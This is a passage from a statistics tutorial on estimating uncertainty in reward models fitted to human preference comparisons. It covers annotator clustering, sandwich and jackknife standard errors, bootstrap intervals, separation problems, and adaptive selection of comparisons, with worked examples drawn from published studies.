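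Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze both this practice and an alternative that treats the ranking as a single observation. The alternative uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e^reward. If this model holds and the reward is linear, both methods converge to the true θ, but the likelihood of the full ranking uses the data more efficiently. When all rewards are equal, a ranking of nine responses carries as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons instead of 10.8, which reduces the standard error by only about 6%. But the analyst has to assume that people's lower ranks follow the same rule as their first choices.

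### How large the correlations are

There is little direct evidence on the size of these correlations in preference data, and apparently none for people who share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. They suspect it could be substantial, because a small number of vendors employ many of the annotators and stress or exposure to disturbing material could affect whole teams. In their illustration, 1,000 people make one comparison each and work in groups of 200. An assumed correlation of 0.1 within the groups would give a design effect of 20.9, making the 1,000 comparisons equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

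Correlation between comparisons is different from a shift in their average. If 20% of comparisons take place under conditions that make a comforting response 15 percentage points more likely to win, its overall win rate rises by 3 points, regardless of the correlation. Starting from even odds, that adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. Clustered standard errors do not detect such a shift. If all annotators work for one vendor, clustering by vendor gives a single cluster whose total score is zero at the fitted θ, so the clustered variance is also zero.

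Correlations within annotators and within pairs are easier to measure. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories, one by a model trained for reasoning and one by a model without that training. The researchers fitted a logistic model in which the log-odds of preferring the reasoning model's story varied between annotators and between pairs. Across separate fits for three matchups and six questions, the median variance was 0.38 between annotators and 0.28 between pairs. Near even odds, this annotator variance corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 between two votes by the same person. For a reward model whose only feature is which kind of model wrote the story, this is also the correlation between the two votes' score contributions.

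Such a correlation matters little when each person casts 20 votes, where the design effect is about 2.5, but with 1,200 votes per person the design effect would be nearly 100. In the story data, the correlation was large enough to change the conclusions. In one matchup, annotators preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives an interval of about 52% to 68%, but the model that accounts for both kinds of clustering gives 43% to 78%, which includes 50%.

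The correlation between different annotators' votes on the same pair was only 0.030 for overall preference, which gives a design effect of 1.18 with seven votes per pair. The low correlation is consistent with the students' low agreement, since people who rarely agree on a pair also rarely repeat one another's errors. Accounting only for correlation within pairs would therefore have missed most of the dependence. When the researchers resampled whole story pairs, 10 of the 18 results excluded an even split, but when they resampled annotators, only 5 did.

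These figures come from one literary task with seven students from a single university. With only seven people, even unlimited votes per person would give a 95% interval for the variance between annotators of 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate. Correlations could be much smaller for factual or coding tasks, because people are more likely to agree about what makes an answer good. Ghafouri and colleagues identified inconsistent annotators, which also suggests that errors cluster by annotator, but they did not estimate a design effect.

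### Few clusters and unequal clusters

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, because each cluster supplies only one total score. In the example with five annotators, M is the sum of only five squares. The totals are also too small on average, for the same reason that the errors y − p are too small in any small sample. The most common correction, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₁, multiplies the variance by approximately G/(G − 1), raising the standard error from 0.48 to 0.54. Analysts also commonly replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five clusters. The interval for the weight then runs from −0.65 to 2.34, compared with 0.42 to 1.28 for the model-based interval. Because the wider interval includes zero, the data no longer give clear evidence that people like sources.

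If the totals are equally variable and normally distributed, an interval without either correction has about 85% coverage with five annotators and 93% with 20.

Unequal clusters cause more serious problems. Suppose one of the 20 annotators makes 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and the other 19 share the rest equally. The standard error more than doubles, from 0.114 to 0.257, because half the fit depends on one person's taste. That person also pulls the fitted weight halfway toward their own, which makes their total score look small, so the uncorrected sandwich estimator gives only about 0.144. Multiplying the variance by 20/19 barely changes that.

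The cluster jackknife handles this case much better. It refits the model without each annotator in turn and computes

(G − 1)/G × Σ_g (θ̂₋g − θ̂)(θ̂₋g − θ̂)ᵀ,

where θ̂₋g is the estimate without annotator g. In the example it gives about 0.259, close to the true value. For linear regression, this is the estimator that MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₃, and they report that it usually produces the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. Simulations in MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, also favor jackknife methods when clusters are few or very unequal. For a linear reward model with 143 annotators, the jackknife takes 143 logistic regressions, which is usually affordable.

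Even the jackknife can fail if only a few clusters provide information about a particular weight. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) studies a method for estimating the effect of a policy that only some clusters adopt. Jackknife standard errors were always much better than the usual ones, but tests based on them could still reject far too often when few clusters had adopted the policy. The same could happen in preference data if only three of 100 annotators saw a response with a legal disclaimer, because the data would effectively have three clusters for estimating the weight on disclaimers.

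The number of clusters also limits how many weights the data can assess at once. The G total scores sum to zero, so M has rank at most G − 1. With 143 annotators and 4,096 features, at least 3,954 linearly independent combinations of weights have a clustered variance of exactly zero. Standard errors for individual weights may look reasonable, but a reward difference that depends only on one of these combinations would appear to be known perfectly.

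### Missing identifiers

Clustering by annotator requires knowing who made each comparison, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data do not reliably include this information. Prompts are easier to identify, usually by matching identical text, but clustering by prompt does not replace clustering by annotator.

Clustering by a unit narrower than the annotator doesn't work well either. Suppose the data on the 20 annotators identify only work sessions, with ten sessions per person and 50 comparisons per session. Clustering by session treats each person's ten sessions as if they came from ten different people, and gives a standard error of 0.041 instead of 0.114. Clustering by a broader group that keeps all of a person's comparisons together, such as their office, would account for the correlation but leave fewer clusters.

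If no suitable grouping exists, an analyst can report standard errors for a range of assumed correlations. With 500 comparisons per person and a model-based standard error of 0.020, the adjusted standard error is 0.049 for a correlation of 0.01 and 0.143 for a correlation of 0.1. This range is too wide for many purposes. A developer who stores an anonymous ID for each annotator can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it.

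### Modeling the differences between annotators

An alternative to clustering is to include the differences between annotators in the preference model. In a random-effects model, annotator g has the weight θ + u_g, where u_g comes from a normal distribution whose variance the fit estimates along with θ. The likelihood of each annotator's choices is an average over the distribution of u_g.

A random-effects fit can use the data more efficiently because it treats 5,000 comparisons by one person as information about only one person. In the example with one dominant annotator, it gives all 20 people nearly equal weight and has a standard error of about 0.115 instead of 0.257. However, its estimate will differ from the pooled one if prolific annotators have unusual tastes, because the pooled fit describes the average comparison and the random-effects fit describes the average annotator.

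The two approaches can estimate different numbers even when everyone makes the same number of comparisons. If individual weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and z is always 1 or −1, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit approaches a weight of about 0.61, while the random-effects model estimates the average of 1. Clustering gives a valid standard error for 0.61 but does not change the estimate.

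Estimation becomes difficult when annotators differ in more than one respect. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models for people who each compare every pair in a set of items. In one data set, 303 students compared all 15 pairs of six universities. The exact likelihood of one such model requires 303 integrals, each in five or 15 dimensions depending on how the analyst writes the model. Cattelan instead uses a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of two comparisons at a time. Because this is not a true likelihood, the standard errors come from a sandwich estimator with one cluster per student. In simulations with 100 people and four items, the resulting 95% intervals covered the true item scores 93% to 96% of the time.

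The review also covers random effects for items, which allow for qualities that the recorded features miss and address the same problem as the shared-response sandwich estimator. At the time, the available software fitted them with an approximation that works poorly for yes-or-no outcomes, and no theory covered the pairwise likelihood when the data form one long chain of related comparisons. Software has since improved, and the story study used a standard package to fit effects for annotators and pairs together, but the estimated variance between pairs was exactly zero in 6 of its 18 fits. Such estimates are common when there are few clusters, and they more likely reflect a lack of data than identical pairs.

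Random effects require too many parameters when a reward model has many features. If every weight can vary between annotators and any two weights can vary together, 20 features require 210 variances and covariances, and 4,096 features require more than 8 million. An analyst therefore has to choose in advance which weights vary, and the standard errors depend on that choice. The clustered sandwich estimator doesn't require this choice, but it still requires enough annotators.

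## The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by refitting the model many times instead of applying a variance formula. The analyst treats the data set as a stand-in for the population, draws new data sets from it and measures how much the refitted weights vary. Bradley Efron introduced the method in 1979.

For a linear reward model with N comparisons, the steps are:

1. Fit θ̂ to the original comparisons.
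2. Draw N comparisons at random with replacement, each with its prompt, responses and choice. Some comparisons appear several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the model to this resample with the same features and penalty, and record the new estimate θ̂*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually at least 1,000.
5. Take the standard deviation of the θ̂* values as the standard error, or turn their distribution into an interval.

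If the developer chose the penalty by looking at the data, step 3 should choose it again for each resample, because the choice also varies from sample to sample. The analyst can compute any quantity that depends on θ, such as the reward difference between two responses, in each refit and estimate its uncertainty from the resulting values. More resamples reduce only the simulation error, which is about 7% of the standard error with 100 resamples and 2% with 1,000. Estimating the ends of a 95% interval takes more resamples than estimating the standard error, because only 25 refits in 1,000 lie beyond each end.

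### Percentile, pivot and studentized intervals

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refits.

The pivot interval assumes that the refits vary around θ̂ the way θ̂ varies around the true value. If the two percentiles are q₁ and q₂, it runs from 2θ̂ − q₂ to 2θ̂ − q₁. This is the percentile interval mirrored around θ̂, so a long right tail of refits becomes a long left side of the interval.

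The studentized interval also uses a standard error, SE*, for each refit. It runs from θ̂ − t₂SE to θ̂ − t₁SE, where t₁ and t₂ are the lower and upper percentiles of (θ̂* − θ̂)/SE*.

The table applies all three methods to two earlier examples with a single pair of responses. The bootstrap rows show the results with unlimited resamples.

| Interval for the reward difference | 70 of 100 choose a | 396 of 400 choose a |
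|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.42 to 1.28 | 3.61 to 5.58 |
| Likelihood-ratio | 0.43 to 1.29 | 3.75 to 5.77 |
| Percentile | 0.45 to 1.32 | 3.89 to 5.99 |
| Pivot | 0.37 to 1.25 | 3.20 to 5.30 |
| Studentized | 0.42 to 1.27 | 3.90 to 5.58 |

The intervals differ much more in the second example, where the refits have a long right tail. The pivot interval starts at 3.20, but a true difference of 3.20 would produce four or fewer choices for b in less than one study in 2,000. The pivot interval's assumption fails because the estimate's standard error changes with the true difference, from 0.26 at 3.2 to 0.50 at 4.6. The percentile and studentized intervals start somewhat too high, because a true difference of 3.9 would produce four or fewer choices for b in about 10% of studies.

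The percentile interval does not depend on the scale, so applying σ to its ends gives the percentile interval for the choice probability. A pivot interval for that probability would run from 98.25% to 100%, which corresponds to a reward difference between 4.03 and infinity. The studentized interval is better in large samples because the error in its one-sided coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. But it needs a reliable standard error for every refit, which a handful of choices for b cannot provide.

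### Why it agrees with the sandwich

Suppose comparison i appears wᵢ times in a resample. The refit solves Σwᵢsᵢ = 0, and a first-order expansion around θ̂ gives

θ̂* − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ Σ wᵢsᵢ,

with every score contribution computed at θ̂. The counts wᵢ have mean 1 and variance close to 1. They also have a slight negative correlation, which drops out because the score contributions add up to zero at θ̂. The variance of the sum over resamples is therefore Σssᵀ, which is M, and the variance of the refits is approximately H⁻¹MH⁻¹. The bootstrap thus estimates the same variance as the sandwich for independent data, with prompts treated as random.

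*GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do office work and compared its output with the original model's on 220 tasks. The trained model won 152 times, tied 15 times and lost 53 times, which is a win rate of 72.5% if a tie counts as half a win. The paper resampled tasks and got an interval of 66.8% to 78.2%. The sandwich formula gives 66.9% to 78.1% for the same counts.

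A parametric bootstrap keeps every z and draws new choices with the fitted probabilities p. The middle matrix is then Σp(1 − p)zzᵀ = H, so the variance of the refits is H⁻¹. Like the textbook standard error, this version is valid only if the preference model is correct.

Resampling comparisons one by one also ignores dependence between them, as the unclustered sandwich does. The numbers of times two comparisons by the same annotator appear in a resample are nearly uncorrelated, so the product of their score contributions adds almost nothing to the variance across resamples. In the earlier example, five annotators chose the response with a source 18, 18, 17, 9 and 8 times out of 20. Resampling the 100 comparisons gives a standard error of about 0.22, while the clustered sandwich gives 0.48.

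### Choosing what to resample

The remedy is to draw whole clusters, such as annotators, and include all of a cluster's comparisons each time it is drawn. These comparisons then share one count, so the variance of the sum becomes ΣS_gS_gᵀ, which is the clustered M.

The choice of resampling unit usually matters far more than the type of interval, because each unit corresponds to a different imagined repetition of the study. The table uses the earlier example in which 20 annotators judge the same 500 pairs, one from each of 500 prompts, and the weight varies between annotators and between prompts.

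| Unit | What a repetition would change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Every comparison has a new annotator and a new prompt | 0.020 |
| Prompt | The same 20 people judge new prompts | 0.030 |
| Annotator | 20 new people judge the same prompts | 0.114 |
| Annotator and prompt | 20 new people judge new prompts | 0.119 |

To resample annotators and prompts together, the analyst draws each separately and multiplies the counts. If an annotator comes up twice and a prompt three times, their comparison appears six times. Art Owen analyzed this scheme in 2007 under the name pigeonhole bootstrap. For large numbers of annotators and prompts, its middle matrix is

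M_annotator + M_prompt + M_both,

whereas the two-way sandwich subtracts M_both. The bootstrap variance therefore cannot be negative, but it is too large. If the comparisons are in fact independent, all three matrices are about equal and the variance is three times what it should be. In the example, M_both is small compared with M_annotator, so the standard error is 0.119 instead of 0.116.

Su and colleagues used different resampling units in two tables. For their main ranking, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to pairwise results between AI models. They reported the scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds and one unit of reward is 174 points. They resampled the wins, ties and losses within each compared pair 10,000 times, each time refitting all the scores on the whole comparison graph with GLM-5.3 fixed at 1,667 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,774, with an interval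 of 1,750 to 1,798.

These intervals show how much the estimates would vary if every pair were compared again the same number of times and results in different pairs were independent. Independence is doubtful if the same piece of work is compared with several others, because a poor answer to one task would tend to lose to all of them. In that case, the intervals are probably too narrow for claims about new tasks.

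The other table compares three further-trained variants of one model with that model on the same tasks. One variant scored 34 points above the starting model, with an interval from 14 below to 84 above. Su and colleagues resampled whole tasks and used the same draw for all three variants. For a single variant with one result per task, resampling tasks is the same as resampling results. The shared draw matters for differences between variants because it preserves any tendency of the variants to do well on the same tasks. The best and worst variants are 43 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 25. The standard error of their difference is 35 if their errors are independent, but 25 if the correlation is 0.5. Every difference interval in the paper includes zero.

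These intervals estimate how much the scores would vary across new tasks of the same kind, with the same judge. They also treat the starting model's score as fixed at 1,362, although the first table gives it an interval of 1,306 to 1,414. A comparison between a variant and another model in the main ranking would have to include the error in the starting model's score. If that error is independent of the variant's own error, the standard error of the variant's score rises from 25 to about 37.

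In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, GPT-5 won 60% of the 140 votes in its matchup with GPT-4o and kept a majority in 99.9% of the resamples of story pairs. This implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but the standard error would be 4.1 points even if the votes were independent.

The pair bootstrap gives such a small error partly because the same seven students voted on every pair, so their individual leanings add nothing to the spread. The error could also be small by chance, since the matchup has only 20 pairs. The 99.9% describes how these seven students would judge new stories by the same models. Resampling students shows how other students might judge the same stories, and the majority for GPT-5 is then no longer clear. The study's random-effects model covers new students and new stories together, which neither bootstrap does.

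### Chatbot Arena's test

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared the pivot bootstrap with the sandwich before choosing intervals for Chatbot Arena's ranking. They replayed 213,576 past votes and computed both intervals for samples of different sizes. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap intervals in small samples, and narrower in large ones. Both methods had 100% coverage. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had widened the intervals to cover all the scores at once and took the fit to the full set of votes as the truth. They note that coverage means less here than in a simulation.

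They also simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model with known scores. The bootstrap and sandwich intervals had almost the same average width, and they concluded that both methods would have good coverage in practice. They chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

The widths are nearly identical, as the first-order expansion predicts. But a narrower interval is better only if it still covers the true value often enough, and the replay could not be used to check coverage. The gap in the replay may come from how each method widened its intervals to cover all the scores. A better argument for the sandwich is that it takes less computation. It needs one fit where the bootstrap needs hundreds, and the site was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 new votes a day.

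The simulation also excluded conditions that can make the bootstrap unreliable. In its main setting, all scores lay between 0 and 1, so the strongest model would beat the weakest at most 73% of the time. The votes were independent, so the simulation did not test the effect of repeated votes from the same person.

### Resamples with no finite estimate

A resample leaves out a given comparison with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37%. If an item has lost only once, about 37% of resamples contain no loss for it, and its score in those resamples is infinite.

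Resamples that omit an agent's few wins or losses probably explain some very wide intervals in a ranking of coding agents. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 50 matches in which 11 agents hid bugs for one another to find, and resampled the matches 1,000 times. The leading agent had eight wins, one draw and one loss. Its score was 2.82, with an interval from 1.30 to 9.48. A draw counts as half a loss, so the leader's score becomes infinite when a resample contains neither the draw nor the loss, which happens 13% of the time. The agent in tenth place had only one win, and 36% of resamples omit that win.

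A finite upper end of the leader's interval therefore probably reflects where the optimizer stopped. Two of the lowest-ranked agents have the same lower end, −12.57, which fits this explanation. Minn and colleagues also center the scores around zero, so an extreme score for one agent shifts the scores of all the others. If one of 11 scores falls by 11, centering raises the other ten by 1 each.

The same thing can happen to one weight in a large data set. In the earlier example with legal disclaimers, annotators rejected the disclaimer in only two of 10,000 comparisons. About 14% of resamples contain neither comparison, and in those resamples the disclaimer's weight goes to infinity.

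Discarding the resamples with infinite estimates does not solve the problem, because they have the most extreme estimates. When 396 of 400 annotators choose a, 1.8% of resamples contain no choice for b. The bootstrap standard error is 0.55 if the analyst discards them, 0.89 if the optimizer stops at a reward difference of 10, and 2.1 if it stops at 20. The percentile interval is the same in all three cases, since fewer than 2.5% of the refits are infinite. When more than 2.5% are infinite, the correct upper end of the interval is infinity. A small ridge penalty makes every refit finite, but then the penalty determines where the interval ends.

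### Few clusters

Resampling clusters does not make up for having few of them. With five annotators, there are only 126 different resamples, however many the computer draws. In the example with five annotators, the percentile interval for the weight is 0.04 to 2.09, which excludes zero, but the interval based on the t-distribution is −0.65 to 2.34, which includes it. With the seven students in the story study, there are 1,716 different resamples. If the students' averages follow a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true mean about 88% of the time.

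Random signs work better than random counts for testing a hypothesis. Suppose we test whether the weight on sources is zero. At θ = 0 the model predicts 10 choices out of 20 for each of the five annotators, so their total scores are +8, +8, +7, −1 and −2, which sum to 20. If the hypothesis is true and the totals are symmetric around zero, every combination of signs is equally likely. Eight of the 32 combinations give a sum at least as far from zero as 20, so the p-value is 0.25. This is a simple form of the wild cluster bootstrap. Its result correctly reflects how little evidence five people provide, but with five annotators the p-value can never be below 2/32, or about 0.06.

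### Many features

A resample contains, on average, 63% of the original comparisons, and the rest of its entries are repeats. Repeats add no new directions in feature space, so the refit estimates the same number of weights from fewer distinct comparisons.

Separated resamples can make the bootstrap useless even when the original data have a finite estimate. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a large data set with random labels is almost certain to be separated if it has more than half as many features as data points, and almost certain not to be if it has fewer. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons in which annotators choose at random, the original data almost certainly have a finite estimate. But a resample contains only about 6,320 distinct comparisons, which is less than twice the number of features, so almost every resample is separated. Separation is even more likely when annotators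 have real preferences instead of choosing at random.

In 2018, Noureddine El Karoui and Elizabeth Purdom found that the bootstrap also fails in linear regression, where the estimates stay finite. As the number of features per observation grows, resampling whole observations makes intervals far too wide, while resampling the residuals makes them too narrow because the fit has already absorbed part of the noise. With 0.41 features per observation, the residuals have only 59% of the noise variance, so the standard error is about 0.77 times the correct value. They also found that the jackknife severely overestimates the variance in this setting.

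### Cheaper versions

The derivation of the bootstrap variance uses only the mean, variance and correlation of the counts, so other random weights work too. A common choice is to draw each weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, as in the Bayesian bootstrap that Donald Rubin proposed in 1981. For clustered data, all comparisons in a cluster get the same weight.

Exponential weights are never zero, so they cannot remove an item's only loss. If item a wins 99 of 100 comparisons, the ordinary bootstrap gives an infinite estimate in 37% of resamples, while exponential weights give a percentile interval from 3.3 to 8.3. They do not help if the original data are separated. They also require as many refits as the ordinary bootstrap, which is a serious obstacle for neural reward models because each member of a bootstrapped ensemble needs its own training run.

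A one-step bootstrap avoids the refits by taking a single Newton step from θ̂ for each resample:

θ̂* = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ wᵢsᵢ.

With H fixed at its original value, each resample requires only a new weighted sum of the score contributions. For 4,096 features, recomputing H would take thousands of times as much arithmetic. But the formula uses the same approximation as the sandwich, so it gives the same standard error up to simulation noise. The draws are still useful for quantities without a simple variance formula, such as a model's rank.

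A single Newton step can also hide separation from the analyst. If a is chosen over b in 396 of 400 comparisons, a resample with no choices for b has an infinite estimate, but the single step gives 5.61.

The infinitesimal jackknife needs no random draws. Instead of removing a cluster, it asks how fast the estimate changes as the cluster's weight changes. Differentiating the weighted score equation gives a rate of H⁻¹S_g. Squaring these rates and adding them up gives

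H⁻¹(ΣS_gS_gᵀ)H⁻¹,

which is the clustered sandwich. With one comparison per cluster, it is the ordinary sandwich.

The ordinary jackknife differs from the infinitesimal version because removing a cluster also changes H. In the example with five annotators, removing the one who chose the sourced response only eight times raises the weight by 0.39, while the infinitesimal version predicts 0.29. The standard errors are 0.56 for the ordinary jackknife and 0.48 for the infinitesimal version, and the larger one is safer here. But the rates H⁻¹S_g need no refits and are useful for finding annotators who have a large effect on the reward.

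### Bagged posteriors

A Bayesian describes uncertainty about θ with a posterior distribution, which combines a prior with the likelihood. If the preference model is wrong, the posterior's width is wrong in the same way as the model-based standard error. Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller study a remedy called the bagged posterior, which is the average of the posteriors computed from each resample.

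In large samples, the variance of this averaged posterior is H⁻¹, from the width of each posterior, plus H⁻¹MH⁻¹, from the spread of their centers. If the model is correct and the comparisons are independent, the two terms are equal and the intervals are 41% wider than necessary. Drawing 2N comparisons in each resample removes this excess by halving the variance. The result is the average of the model-based and sandwich variances, so it is too small when dependence makes the model-based variance far too small. For the five annotators, drawing ten annotators in each resample gives a standard error of 0.37, compared with 0.48 from the clustered sandwich.

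## Comparisons chosen in the light of earlier answers

Human answers cost money, so developers and leaderboards often use the answers they already have to decide which comparison to request next. This practice, called active selection, can save many comparisons, but it makes the choice of later comparisons depend on earlier answers.

### Which comparison to request

Each comparison adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix H. In the earlier example with cited sources and a weight of 0.85, pairs that differed by three sources were more informative than pairs that differed by one or six, so a developer with that estimate would request a difference of three. If the early answers had given an estimate of 2 instead, a comparison would add 0.105 to H at a difference of one, 0.022 at three and almost nothing at six, so the developer would request a difference of one. The developer's choice depends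 on an estimate of p, so it can be a bad one while that estimate is poor.

With several features, a rule has to turn the matrix into a single number. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe D-optimal design, which maximizes the logarithm of the determinant of H. One more comparison raises it by

log(1 + p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z),

where zᵀH⁻¹z is the estimated variance of the reward difference. The rule therefore favors pairs whose reward difference is poorly known and whose outcome is hard to predict. Other rules in the survey use the variance of the reward difference alone. In the example with sources, they would always request a difference of six, which at a weight of 0.85 provides about a third as much information as a difference of three.

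### Why the usual variance can survive

Under active selection, the z of the hundredth comparison depends on the first 99 answers, so the score contributions are no longer independent. They are still uncorrelated if the preference model is correct and earlier answers affect a new answer only through the choice of z. Once the developer has chosen z, y equals p on average, so s = (y − p)z averages zero given all earlier comparisons and answers. The product of an earlier and a later contribution also averages zero, because the earlier one is already known when the later comparison is made. The variance of the total score therefore has no cross terms and equals the expected value of H.

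Terms of this kind are martingale differences, which have their own central limit theorem. The theorem implies that θ̂ is approximately normal with variance H⁻¹ under two main conditions: no single comparison dominates the total, and the average information per comparison approaches a fixed matrix. The second condition holds if the selection probabilities settle at limits that do not depend on how the early comparisons happened to turn out. When both conditions hold, the developer can compute H⁻¹ as if the comparisons had been planned in advance.

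This argument fails when an annotator with stable tastes makes many comparisons, because their earlier answers help predict the later ones. Liu and colleagues consider valid inference largely an open problem when data are collected adaptively and annotators also differ.

### Where it fails

Selection probabilities may never settle. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a platform drops A if it trails after 100 comparisons but otherwise collects 900 more. The information about the reward difference is then either 25 or 250, depending on the first 100 answers. A's estimated lead averages −0.07 instead of zero, because the platform stops collecting data after a bad start, while later comparisons pull a good start back toward zero. Among the studies that drop A, the average is −0.16. By symmetry, the ordinary 95% interval keeps its coverage in this example, but about three in five of the intervals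 that miss zero lie below it. If the platform drops A only when the interval lies entirely below zero, coverage falls to about 93%.

Stopping when a result looks good makes intervals more misleading. Suppose a developer compares two equally good responses, checks the 95% interval after every 100 comparisons and stops as soon as it excludes zero. With up to ten checks, the developer finds a false preference in about 19% of studies instead of 5%. Without a limit on the number of checks, a false finding is eventually certain. These errors arise because the normal approximation assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but here the sample size depends on the estimate.

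If the preference model is wrong, the best-fitting parameter also depends on the mix of comparisons. In the earlier example where no single weight fitted both groups, an equal mix of one-source and three-source differences gave a weight of 0.549. At that weight, a difference of three provides five times as much information as a difference of one, so an active selection rule would keep selecting pairs that differ by three. The fitted weight would drift toward 0.46, the weight for those pairs alone, and the interval would narrow around a value determined by the selection rule.

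### Weighting by the selection probability

Inverse-probability weighting keeps the target fixed. Let q be the probability with which the rule selected the pair it actually showed. The developer divides each score contribution by its q and solves

Σ (y − p)z/q = 0.

A pair with selection probability q appears with that probability and then counts 1/q times, so q cancels. Given the past, the expected weighted contribution is the sum of (π − p)z over all available pairs, whatever the rule. It equals zero at the best-fitting parameter for equally common pairs, so the martingale argument works again even if the preference model is wrong. The weighted matrices are

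H = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ/q and M = Σ (y − p)²zzᵀ/q²,

and the variance is H⁻¹MH⁻¹ as before. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) develops general theory for weighted fits to such data.

Weighting also requires every relevant pair to have some chance of selection, which rules out always requesting the single most informative pair.

Chatbot Arena's published rule is random in the required way. Chiang and colleagues select a pair with probability proportional to the expected narrowing of the interval for its win rate,

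√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where v is the pair's estimated variance and n its number of votes so far. If v is the same for two pairs, the rule selects a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. The researchers justify their intervals by assuming that every selection probability stays above some positive minimum and converges to a limit.

On votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the adaptive rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, while random selection needed 6,800. For the scores it needed 16,400 instead of 17,200, a saving of only about 5%, probably because scores already combine information from many pairs. This test measured interval width. In a separate simulation with 20 trials per setting, coverage was centered on the nominal level.

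Weighting can greatly reduce precision. Suppose a reward model has one weight, every comparison has z = 1 and is nearly even, and two kinds of pair matter equally. If the selection rule gives one kind only 10% of the 10,000 comparisons, each of those comparisons counts nine times as much as each of the others. The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.033, which is what about 3,600 evenly spread comparisons would give. If that kind gets only 1%, the standard error is 0.10, equivalent to about 400 evenly spread comparisons. If the preference model is correct, the unweighted fit is still valid and avoids this loss, so weighting widens the interval in exchange for protection against a wrong model.

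### Recent methods for adaptive preference data

A language model acting as a judge can recover part of that precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the judge predict votes for every pair on a large pool of prompts that no human has judged, then uses the weighted human votes to correct the average error in these predictions. A biased judge therefore does not shift the target, and 1/q multiplies only the part of the score contribution that the judge did not predict. The method also estimates how much to rely on the judge for each pair. In synthetic experiments, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision.

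The judge cannot completely replace human votes, because people's choices are partly random. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's selection probability falls to zero, no estimator that is stable under small changes in the true probabilities can estimate that pair's win rate with error proportional to 1/√T after T votes. Like Arena's, their intervals require a minimum selection probability and convergence. They also require each round's prompt and potential votes to be drawn independently from one fixed population, which rules out a changing user base and repeat voters with stable tastes.

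Varied prompts can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, give each language model its own weights on the features of the prompt. At step t of the first stage, their algorithm selects a random pair of models with probability 1/t^α. Otherwise it compares the model with the highest estimated reward for the current prompt against a random opponent, as it always does in the second stage. The theory assumes that each model is the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts, so every model still gets compared. It also assumes a limit on how often the two best models are nearly tied, because small estimation errors could keep changing the selection in those cases.

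Under these assumptions, Lu and colleagues derive normal approximations that use the dependent data from both stages. The guarantee requires a correct preference model and a long first stage. If all pairs are available, the required length grows roughly as the 10.9th power of the number of models at the value of α they recommend. For five models that is about 40 million steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm may work with far fewer steps, but the theorem would not justify its intervals in that case.

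### Intervals valid at any stopping time

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every comparison, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. A developer can therefore check the intervals continuously and stop for any reason.

For a single pair, let π₀ be a candidate value for the probability that annotators choose a. After each comparison, the analyst computes the likelihood of all the answers so far, averaged uniformly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and divides it by their likelihood under π₀. If π₀ is the true probability, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every π₀ whose ratio has never reached 20.

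Suppose 260 of 400 annotators choose a. For the choice probability, the interval computed from only the ratio after the last comparison runs from 57% to 73%, compared with 60% to 70% for the ordinary interval. For the reward difference, it runs from 0.27 to 0.98 instead of 0.41 to 0.82. This interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary one, so matching the ordinary width would take roughly three times as many comparisons. A rule may also use earlier answers to decide when to show the pair again, because the ratio doesn't change in the meantime. But the choice probability must stay the same throughout, and an annotator's earlier answers must not help predict the next answer.

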